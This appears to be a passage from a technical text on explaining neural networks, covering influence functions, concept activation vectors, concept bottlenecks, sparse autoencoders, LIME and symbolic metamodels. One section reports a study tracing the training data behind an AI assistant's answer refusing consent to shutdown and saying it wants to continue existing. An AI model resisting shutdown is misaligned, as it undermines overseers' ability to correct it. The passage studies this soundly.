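Estimating the resulting change in test loss adds another approximation. For a test value of 1, the loss falls by 4, from 4.5 at the original estimate of 4 to 0.5 at the new estimate of 2. The formula multiplies the gradient at the original estimate, 3, by the estimated change of −1.5, which gives a fall of 4.5. This calculation assumes a constant gradient, but the loss flattens out as the estimate approaches 1.

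### The dispute over deep networks

The formula works well for models such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. Koh and Liang tested it on handwritten digits, and the predicted changes closely matched those from actual retraining. They also tested a small image network with 2,616 weights, whose training had not fully converged. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

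Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found much worse agreement with retraining in larger networks. For the digit image with the highest test loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 in the small network but 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, correlations were below 0.15. These figures come from only one or two test images per network, and Basu and colleagues found that the choice of test image alone could make a large difference. But the correlation also fell with depth and width in tiny networks for which they could compute the Hessian exactly.

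They give several reasons for the decline. A deep network's loss has many low points, so retraining may end up at a different one. The loss also curves more sharply in deeper networks, which makes the straight-line estimate less accurate. Large networks also need an approximation of H⁻¹, which adds error. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss more like a bowl, helped in some networks. In a tiny network trained to classify iris flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without.

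The retraining results can be unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network a little longer without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image from 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts and found that three of them dominate:

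- Retraining from scratch starts from random weights, while the influence formula starts from the trained ones.
- Programs add a small constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, and this has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining can include the effect of training for longer.

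The errors from the straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse were much smaller in most networks. According to Bae and colleagues, the formula really estimates the weights θ that minimise

D(θ, θₛ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖²

θₛ is the list of trained weights, and here a positive ε lowers the weight of example z. D measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved from those of the trained network. The last term penalises changes to the weights, and λ sets how heavily. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. It answers the question of how the network would change if it had to do worse on this example while keeping its weights and its other predictions almost the same.

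In tests of five networks on handwritten digits, the correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. The correlation between the estimates and the new quantity ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

The reply explains what the formula computes, which is enough for some purposes. A developer who wants to find mislabelled examples needs a useful ranking, not a prediction of how a retrained network would behave. But a patient who asks whether the model would have made the same mistake without certain records is asking about retraining, and an estimate that keeps the network close to its present state can't answer that reliably.

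### Influence in large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest network it had been applied to before had 300 million. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's incoming activations are independent of the gradients at its output. Each layer's part of the Hessian then reduces to two matrices small enough to invert. They also computed each training gradient once and reused it for dozens of predictions.

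One test concerned an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training passages shared short strings of words with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in the American colonies, and another about an Israeli coalition government.

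For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages shared few words with the answer but were closer to its theme. In the top one, a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another describes a man struggling to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues found similar differences between small and large models in mathematics, programming and transfer between languages.

Influence was usually spread over many passages, which suggests the models were not just reciting a few documents. The researchers also conclude that role-playing behaviour such as the shutdown answer comes from imitating similar descriptions in the training data, not from sophisticated planning. They were surprised to find that a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, its influence fell almost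 to zero.

These results depend on several simplifications. The shutdown answer came from an assistant with further training, but the researchers computed the influences for models that had completed only pretraining, the first stage of training. They searched only a fraction of the training text and considered only some of the weights in each layer, so they may have missed more influential passages. They checked their estimates against the quantity Bae and colleagues proposed, not against retraining. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations of a network during training.

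### Following the whole training run

The most accurate recent method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), treats training as a long series of small updates, each of which depends on the weight given to every example in the current batch. It does not assume that training ends at the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. The method starts from the test loss and works backwards through all the updates. At each one, it calculates how a small change in an example's weight would have changed the test loss, and it adds up these effects.

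They also fix the starting weights and the order of the examples, so retraining has no randomness. The question is then about this particular network, not the average network that the same procedure would produce.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random sets of training examples and retraining. With 1 per cent removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image network and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights. They ran the same tests with EK-FAC and with *TRAK* (2023), a method that compares compressed gradients. These older methods' predictions correlated only weakly with the image network's actual losses (0.25) and were no better than random guesses for Gemma-2B.

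MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly, but its estimate of the effect of removing data is still approximate, because it extends the slope in a straight line. For example, removing 10 from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 lowers their mean by 2, but MAGIC would estimate a drop of 1.5. In the experiments, its predictions also became less accurate as the researchers removed more data.

MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation to explain one prediction as it takes to train the network once. That is acceptable for one puzzling error by a small network, which took 15 minutes on one processor, but not for thousands of predictions by a large model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, which aims to share the computation among predictions. SPELL runs backwards through training for a few well-chosen combinations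 of predictions, then uses the results to estimate how training examples influence each prediction. The table gives the rank correlation, for 500 predictions, between SPELL's estimates and the results of retraining without a random 1 per cent of the data.

| Method | Backward runs through training | Image network, 10 million weights | Language model, 92 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
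| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Cutting the number of runs to a fifth therefore reduces the agreement by about half. Despite its high figures, MAGIC needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and developers may have to adjust theirs to achieve this. The language-model tests in both papers cover only fine-tuning, a short stage of further training on a small dataset, so they don't show that anyone can trace a large model's answer through its pretraining as accurately.

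### From a list of examples to a reason

A ranking of training examples is most useful for finding where an error came from. Koh and Liang tested this with a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They removed 20 children from about 20,000 training patients, leaving only four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. Its weights did not make the cause clear, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when the researchers computed influences for one of the wrong predictions, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

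The pneumonia records would be harder, because many asthmatic patients probably supported the same pattern. Removing any one of them would change little, so none would necessarily stand out. Removing all of them would be a larger change, and Koh and Liang leave the effect of removing a whole group as an open question. But if the list included asthmatic patients who survived, a doctor could look up their files and find out about the intensive care.

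The order of the list also depends on how researchers scale the scores. Examples with a high training loss tend to have large gradients, so unusual or mislabelled examples can rank highest regardless of the prediction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, normalises the scores to prevent this.

Even a perfect ranking would leave the reader to work out what the model learned from each example. When Koh and Liang studied an image network that correctly recognised a clownfish, they found that some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. The scores don't show how a picture of a dog helped the network recognise a fish. *Under the Influence* (2026) similarly warns that, in language models, a training text may score highly because it shares some feature with the query other than the property the researcher is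 studying. Grosse and colleagues saw a theme of survival in both the passage about Hal and the one about the man in the desert. Both passages also describe characters in distress, and the influence scores can't show which of these similarities affected the model.

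## Explaining by human concepts

Concept-based methods start from an idea, such as survival or stripes, instead of an example. A person names the idea and tests whether it affects the prediction.

### Why pixels and words can be the wrong units

People don't recognise a zebra by the brightness of a single pixel. A saliency map may highlight the animal's side, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to the stripes, the fur or the part of the outline in that area. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives examples of questions people would rather ask, such as whether the concept "human" mattered to a prediction, or whether "glass" mattered more than "paper". Words are closer to concepts than pixels are, but they still don't correspond to them exactly. A sarcastic film review may contain only words of praise, and two reviewers can both call a film boring without using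 any of the same words.

A saliency map also covers only one picture. If the cat's ears are brighter in one map than in another, a reader still doesn't know how much ears matter to the class "cat".

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested what people learn from saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written across the bottom that was sometimes wrong. They then removed the captions from test pictures to see whether each network relied more on the picture or on the caption. Fifty people looked at the maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their answers were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and people who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right.

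### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues propose a different measurement, which they call testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, an analyst does the following:

1. Collect photos of striped things and a set of random photos. They don't have to come from the training data, and 30 pictures of a concept were enough in one test.
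2. Run all the photos through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the striped photos from the others. Its boundary is flat, like a sheet of glass. The concept activation vector v is the arrow of length 1 that stands at right angles to the boundary and points to the striped side.
4. Take a photo x of a zebra and compute how fast the network's zebra score rises as the activation moves along v. This rate is the directional derivative.
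5. Do the same for every zebra photo, and count the share with a positive derivative.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random photos, typically 500 times, and check that the result is consistent.

Write a(x) for the activation and h for the rest of the network, which turns the activation into the zebra score. Then

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

TCAV score = (number of zebra photos with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photos)

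Suppose the layer has only two units, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the zebra score for one photo is (2, −1). The derivative is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so this photo counts as positive.

Step 6 is necessary because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. A meaningless vector should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so Kim and colleagues keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had received a high score for zebras. But with 500 repetitions, even a small, steady departure from 0.5 can pass, so passing doesn't show that a concept has a large effect.

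In two widely used image networks, stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. Another network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For mild disease, level 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level, and it often mistook level 1 for level 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less importance.

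### What the score measures

Suppose a class has four photos, and the derivatives for stripes are 0.02, 0.01, 0.3 and −5.0. Three are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. But the average derivative is about −1.17, so on average a step towards stripes lowers the class score sharply, and the 0.75 does not mean that stripes strongly support the class. Kim and colleagues note that the TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative and that an analyst could use a measure that includes the size.

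The score therefore measures how often a small step towards the concept would raise the class score, not how much the stripes already in a photo contributed to it. If the network's zebra score has levelled off because the photo shows plenty of stripes, the derivative can be zero, and the photo then lowers the concept's score.

The vector may also represent something other than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because executives wear suits and ties. The classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, and the analyst names it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) discusses a related objection, that a classifier trained on activations may find a correlation the network doesn't use. TCAV partly addresses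 this, since the derivative shows that the output responds to the vector's direction, but that direction may represent suits rather than executives.

The caption experiment gives some evidence that the scores are right, because for cabs and cucumbers they closely followed what the networks relied on. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reports that people who received TCAV scores almost always identified what the model relied on. But the original paper describes ratings of saliency maps only, so its results don't support that claim.

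### Concept bottleneck models

A developer who knows in advance which concepts matter can build the network around them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns the input x into scores for named concepts, and the second part, f, sees only those scores:

prediction = f(g(x))

One model grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, including bone spurs and a narrow joint space. Another identifies 200 species of birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Both models need concept labels for the training examples, but not for new inputs.

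The developer can train the two parts in three ways. In an independent bottleneck, f learns from the true concept labels. In a sequential one, g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces. A joint bottleneck trains both parts at once to minimise

error on the prediction + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count. None of the three lost accuracy on the X-rays. The joint model had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On birds it misclassified 19.9 per cent of the photos, against 17.5 per cent.

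The design lets a user correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can set its score to zero, and f computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this with concept values that radiologists had already recorded. Replacing two of the ten scores reduced the typical error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. A user can also change a score to test how the model reached its prediction, for example whether it would still have predicted severe arthritis if it had scored the joint space as normal. This test doesn't show how treatment would affect the patient. Swelling can help to predict arthritis without causing it, so correcting the swelling score may improve the prediction even though reducing the swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis.

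Concepts are harder to recover and change in an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on its activations, as in the concept vector method, to recover the same X-ray concepts. The typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. They also point out that even an accurate classifier doesn't show how to change one concept in the activations without changing the others.

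Correcting the concept scores doesn't always help. In a joint model trained with a low λ, replacing them with the true values made the predictions slightly worse, because the scores no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after.

A related problem is leakage, in which unwanted information passes through the concept scores. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites three studies that found it. For example, two bird species might both have black wings. If g scores "black wings" at 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other, f can learn to tell them apart by that difference. A reader sees "black wings" in both explanations, but the network is using information that has nothing to do with wing colour.

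An independent bottleneck is less prone to this problem. Its second part learns from true labels, which for the birds are only 0 or 1, so it can't learn a code hidden in the decimals. But it misclassified 24.0 per cent of the birds, about four percentage points more than the joint model. Some of the joint model's advantage may come from leaked information.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports a more basic failure. It used post-hoc methods to see what the concept scores responded to in the input, and found nothing that matched the meaning of the concepts. This matters because a score called "bone spur" is a good explanation only if the network computes it from bone spurs. However, post-hoc methods make mistakes of their own, so this result is weaker evidence than a failed correction.

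### Finding concepts without a list

Concept vectors and bottlenecks can only test concepts that someone has listed. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a fixed list may miss concepts the model has learned. Looking at single units of the network doesn't solve this, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept is a direction that involves many units.

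Three concepts can share two units if each concept has its own direction. Suppose "law" is the direction (1, 0), "sport" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "food" is (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit changes with all three concepts, so its value alone doesn't identify the topic, but the dot products of the full activation with each direction do. For a text about law, with activation (1, 0), the dot products with "law", "sport" and "food" are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only "law" is positive.

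A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from activations, without labels. It is a small network that turns an activation a into a much longer list z and then rebuilds the activation from it:

z = σ(aW + b)

â = zV + c

W, V, b and c are learned weights, and σ sets values below a threshold to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and its row in V is the direction it stands for. Training minimises

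‖a − â‖² + λ × (number of nonzero latents)

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second rewards using few latents. Sparsity matters because the directions overlap. If a text in the example is equally about law and sport, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Its product with each direction is then about 0.5 instead of 1, so the copy is half the size it should be.

The latents have no labels after training, so researchers usually have a language model write one for each latent from the texts that activate it most.

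### The tests of 2025

Nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so researchers cannot check the latents against a known set of correct concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that researchers had largely avoided this problem by measuring how well the autoencoder copies activations, which is easy to improve but is weak evidence of understanding. In two tests in 2025, researchers instead compared latents with simpler methods on practical tasks.

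*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested concept detection and steering in two Gemma 2 language models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. The detection test measured how well a method recognises text that contains a concept. The steering test added the concept's direction to the activations as the model wrote. Another language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, and a combined score penalised weakness in any of the three.

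| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
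| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The latents did badly even though the list of concepts came from their own labels. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the automatic system that writes the labels, which is biased towards single words over broader ideas. When they chose latents using 144 examples of each concept instead of the labels, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This only matched the score from counting words, and steering did not improve.

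The linear classifier detected concepts almost perfectly but was worse at steering than the latents. A direction that separates texts with a concept from texts without it therefore does not necessarily make the model write about that concept. The same may be true of concept activation vectors, which come from the same kind of classifier.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They used few training examples, rare positive cases, wrong labels, and test texts that differ from the training texts, because latents ought to help in these conditions. For a researcher who already has five standard methods, adding classifiers built on latents brought no average gain in any of them. With plentiful, balanced data, these classifiers beat the standard methods on 2.2 per cent of the datasets.

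An earlier study had found a small advantage for latents when it combined them across all the tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, latents at first outperformed the standard methods on 19.6 per cent of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when they also gave the standard methods a good way of combining tokens.

They also found specific faults. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all. It had learned an English expression rather than the idea of a living room. Another latent detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

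Some latents helped find problems in the data that nobody had been looking for. One was active on sentences that a standard grammar dataset marked as correct, many of which turned out to be ungrammatical. Another distinguished AI-written from human text mainly by punctuation, because the AI texts in the data tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary classifier led to the same two discoveries once the researchers knew to check. They describe their study as one data point and accept that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might improve detection only slightly.

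### The replies and the position in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They label latents with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For example, they label a latent "baseball" if it is active on posts with that tag and inactive on others. They then discard latents that have little effect on the output, keep the 50 best matches and choose a separate steering strength for each. These latents steer almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting.

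This shows that some latents in an autoencoder control the output well and that poor labels had hidden them. It doesn't show that a user can find a good latent for any concept they choose, because Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the best matches, while Wu and colleagues had to find a direction for every concept on their list. The new labels also come from human tags, so naming latents this way again requires a list of concepts.

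A latent that responds only to one concept shows that the concept is present in the network, but the network may not need that latent for its prediction. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Switching off 15 latents that each responded strongly to a particular name left the model correct on 98 per cent of the sentences. The study has a single author and covers only one simple task.

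As of 2026, someone who already has a concept in mind is usually better off collecting labelled examples and using a simple classifier or an average. Sparse autoencoders are more promising for suggesting concepts that nobody has thought of, as long as someone then tests each suggestion by changing the activations.

### Missing concepts and combinations

A concept test can examine concepts that are not among the network's inputs. The pneumonia network received no information about intensive care, but its activations may still differ between patients who were sent there and patients who were not. A hospital with records of those decisions could use them to build a concept vector and test whether moving the activations in that direction lowers the predicted risk. If it did, a doctor would have reason to suspect that the network treats signs of good care as signs of good health. However, the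 vector might represent asthma instead, and someone has to think of intensive care before they can test for it.

Yeh and colleagues describe a way to detect that something is missing. Their completeness score compares how accurately the class can be predicted from the concept scores with how accurate the network is:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

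Completeness is 0.5 if the network is 90 per cent accurate, predictions from the concepts alone can be 70 per cent accurate, and guessing is 50 per cent accurate. A low score suggests that more concepts are needed but doesn't identify them. Omitting even one concept can lower the score greatly. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 1 when an odd number of its independent yes-or-no inputs are 1. Completeness is 1 when all the inputs are named as concepts, but drops to 0 if one is left out, because the missing input decides whether the total is odd or even.

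The two-input version of this model also shows that a concept score reveals little about combinations of concepts. Its output is p + q − 2pq, which is 1 when exactly one of the concepts p and q is present. The derivative with respect to p is 1 − 2q, which is 1 for inputs with p alone and −1 for inputs with q alone. If the class contains equal numbers of both, the TCAV score for p is 0.5, the same as for a random concept, even though every prediction depends on p.

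Bottleneck models can do better if their second part is simple. In the bird model it is a single layer of weights, so a reader can see how much each attribute adds to the score for a species. The X-ray model combines its ten concepts in a small three-layer network, which makes their individual contributions hard to see. When Koh and colleagues replaced that network with a single layer, the model was about as accurate as before, but correcting its concepts helped less, and they could not explain why.

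## Explaining by a simpler substitute model

The last layer of the bird classifier is readable because its developers designed it that way. For an existing network, an analyst can instead fit a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the network, and then read the surrogate. The surrogate learns from the network's outputs rather than from the true outcomes, so the analyst can make more training data by running more inputs through the network.

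Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target model's outputs. If the outputs are categories, a simple measure is the share of inputs on which the two models agree. If they are numbers, researchers often use R². Write f(x) for the target's output, g(x) for the surrogate's, and m for the target's average output over the inputs in the test:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²

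R² is 1 if the surrogate matches every output, and 0 if it does no better than always returning the average.

A surrogate with high fidelity can still be a poor predictor. In *Learning outside the Black-Box*, Crabbe, Zame and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks to predict ratings of red wine, then produced formulas that imitated the networks. The networks predicted the real ratings poorly, with an average R² of 0.18, but the formulas matched the networks' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.96.

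A global surrogate approximates the target model over all inputs, while a local surrogate approximates it only around one input. The fidelity of both depends on which inputs the analyst tests.

### Decision trees distilled from networks

A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "Is the patient over 65?", in which each answer leads to another question or to an output. To distil a network into a tree, an analyst runs many inputs through the network and records its outputs. A program then picks the question that best separates high outputs from low ones, and does the same within each branch until the tree reaches a chosen size.

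The idea dates back to at least the 1990s. Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, mention that Thrun (1995) approximated neural networks with if-then rules and that Craven and Shavlik (1996) used decision trees. Camburu gives a later example, in which Frosst and Hinton (2017) distilled a network into a soft decision tree. Each branching point in a soft tree computes a weighted sum of the input's features and uses it to divide the input between the branches, for example 80 per cent to the left and 20 per cent to the right, instead of sending it down a single branch. This lets gradient-based training adjust the whole tree at once, but a weighted sum of many pixels is harder to read than a question about one feature, such as age.

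If a tree distilled from the pneumonia network had a branch that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk, a developer would see it at once. The absence of such a branch would be much weaker evidence that the network had not learned this pattern. If 5 per cent of the patients had asthma, a tree that did not split on asthma could still agree with the network on all the other patients, for a fidelity of at least 95 per cent.

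### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local surrogate, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It needs only the target model's outputs, and it works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photo.
2. Make altered copies with some parts missing. LIME picks at random how many parts to keep, and then which ones.
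3. Run every copy z through the target model and record the output f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) that falls with its distance D from the original input x.
5. Choose at most K parts and fit a linear model g to the recorded outputs, so that close copies count more than distant ones.

The weight in step 4 is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Step 5 minimises

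Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is a list with a 1 for each part that is present in the copy and a 0 for each part that is missing. The fitted weights of g are the explanation. They are a kind of feature attribution, but they come with a model whose fidelity the analyst can measure.

LIME greys out the missing patches in an image. In a text, it can mask a missing word or replace it with another, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). The analyst must therefore decide what a missing part looks like, which is much like choosing a baseline input.

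One of the first uses of LIME was to explain a classifier that sorted internet newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism". The classifier was a support vector machine, not a neural network, and it was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are parts of message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would probably fail on text from other sources, and its score on held-out messages from the same newsgroups didn't reveal this.

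The units LIME uses, such as image patches, limit what it can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". The presence or absence of single patches can't explain this label because the tone covers the whole picture.

Other surrogates use concepts as inputs. *InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) measures how strongly named concepts are present in each photo and fits linear models that use these measurements to imitate an image classifier. A large weight on "buffet" for the class "dining table", for example, suggests that the classifier might report a table in a photo that shows only a buffet. The system also compares the surrogate's performance with the classifier's for each class, which shows users where the imitation is poor. Users can then raise or lower a concept's influence, but this retrains the surrogate and doesn't by itself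 repair the original network.

### A linear fit and a tree for one review

The toy review scorer shows how much depends on the choice of surrogate. In "The movie was good, it was actually nice.", only "good" and "nice" affect the score, so there are four combinations to imitate. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is

g = 0.15 + 0.3 × good + 0.4 × nice

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing. The table compares this with a fit that favours close copies, in which a copy with one word missing counts half as much as the full review and a copy with both missing counts a quarter as much. The last column is for a small decision tree.

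| Words present | Scorer | Linear fit, equal weights | Linear fit, close copies favoured | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0 |
| "good" | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| "nice" | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.7 |

The first linear fit has an R² of about 0.74. It is wrong by 0.15 on every row, including the full review, whose prediction it is supposed to explain. Camburu notes that LIME in general can be wrong on the prediction it explains. The weights of 0.3 and 0.4 equal the Shapley values for this review, but the linear model adds them to an intercept of 0.15, while Shapley values start from the baseline output of 0 and add up to exactly 0.7.

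Favouring close copies brings the prediction for the full review nearer to 0.7, but it also lowers the weights to 0.2 for "good" and 0.3 for "nice". As distant copies count less, the weights approach 0 and 0.1, because deleting "good" from the full review doesn't change the score and deleting "nice" lowers it by 0.1. Whether "good" appears to matter therefore depends on the setting σ, which readers of the explanation may never see.

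The tree first checks whether the review contains "nice" and, if so, returns 0.7. Otherwise, it checks for "good" and returns 0.6 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. The tree matches the scorer on all four rows because, unlike a sum, it can represent that "good" matters only when "nice" is absent. But it is still a local surrogate. It returns 0.7, while the scorer returns 0.9, for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." Even on the first review, a perfect match doesn't show how the scorer works, because a tree that checks for "good" first, and then for "nice" in both branches, fits equally well.

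### Symbolic metamodels

According to the overview *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), attributions tend to show where a model looks, not how it works. A formula can say more about how the inputs combine. Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, propose imitating the target model with an equation, which they call a symbolic metamodel. Their illustration is a network that predicts the risk of heart disease from age, x₁, and blood pressure, x₂, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The equation that stands in for it is

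g = x₁x₂(1 − x₂e^(−x₁))

A doctor could work out a patient's risk from this with a calculator. Differentiating it shows how fast the risk rises with blood pressure:

∂g/∂x₂ = x₁(1 − 2x₂e^(−x₁))

The rate depends on age, so the two features interact. For some patients the rate is negative. At x₁ = 0.5, the risk rises with blood pressure up to about 0.82 and then falls. The equation is only an illustration, but in a real case this would be a good reason to run the network on such patients to see whether it shows the same pattern. Feature scores for a single patient would be unlikely to reveal this pattern.

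The difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand whether the equation should contain an exponential, a logarithm or something else. An older method, symbolic regression, tries out combinations from a fixed list of building blocks. Alaa and van der Schaar instead use a single family of functions, the Meijer G-functions, which includes most of the familiar ones. A Meijer G-function has two lists of adjustable numbers, a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, and its value at x is

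G(x) = (1/2πi) ∫ [ΠΓ(bⱼ − s) × ΠΓ(1 − aⱼ + s)] / [ΠΓ(1 − bⱼ + s) × ΠΓ(aⱼ − s)] × xˢ ds

The integral follows a path through the complex numbers s. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers. The two products in the numerator use the first few b's and a's, and those in the denominator use the rest.

With a single b on top and no a's, the integrand is just Γ(b − s)xˢ. The integral's value then comes from the points where Γ(b − s) is infinite. For b = 0, these are s = 0, 1, 2, 3, …, and their contributions 1, −x, x²/2, −x³/6, … add up to e^(−x). For other values of b, the result is x^b × e^(−x), so moving b gradually from 0 to 1 turns e^(−x) into x × e^(−x). Longer lists of a's and b's produce log(1 + x), cosines and many other functions.

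Because small changes to the a's and b's change the function smoothly, gradient descent can fit them in the same way that it trains a network:

1. Draw random points from the range of possible inputs and record the target model's outputs.
2. Write the metamodel as a sum of G-functions, one for each feature and one for each product of two features.
3. Adjust the a's and b's step by step to reduce the average squared difference from the target model.
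4. Check whether each fitted function reduces to a familiar expression. If it doesn't, look for nearby values that do, or use a polynomial instead.

The sum in step 2 is a simplification that makes the method practical but rules out some equations. Abroshan and colleagues point out that the sum can't represent a product of three features. It also can't represent the heart disease equation exactly, because x₁x₂²e^(−x₁) is not a sum of functions of x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂.

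Alaa and van der Schaar tested the method on functions they already knew. For e^(−3x), it returned almost exactly e^(−2.99x), with an R² of 0.999. For sin(x) between 0 and 1, it returned a power of x, also with an R² of 0.999. A sine is nearly a straight line over that range, so the formula could match it closely without showing that the function oscillates.

They then applied the method to a model that predicts which breast cancer patients will die within five years. The model, XGBoost, combines many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the risk equation that doctors mostly used. They used metamodels of both to compare which features each relied on, and argued that doctors could use the metamodel's equation for XGBoost without worrying about the original model. But the AUC of 0.83 was measured on XGBoost, so a doctor who uses the metamodel's equation instead needs to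 know how accurate that equation is.

The reviewers for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, liked the idea but discussed two main shortcomings, the limited evaluation and the argument that such formulas are interpretable.

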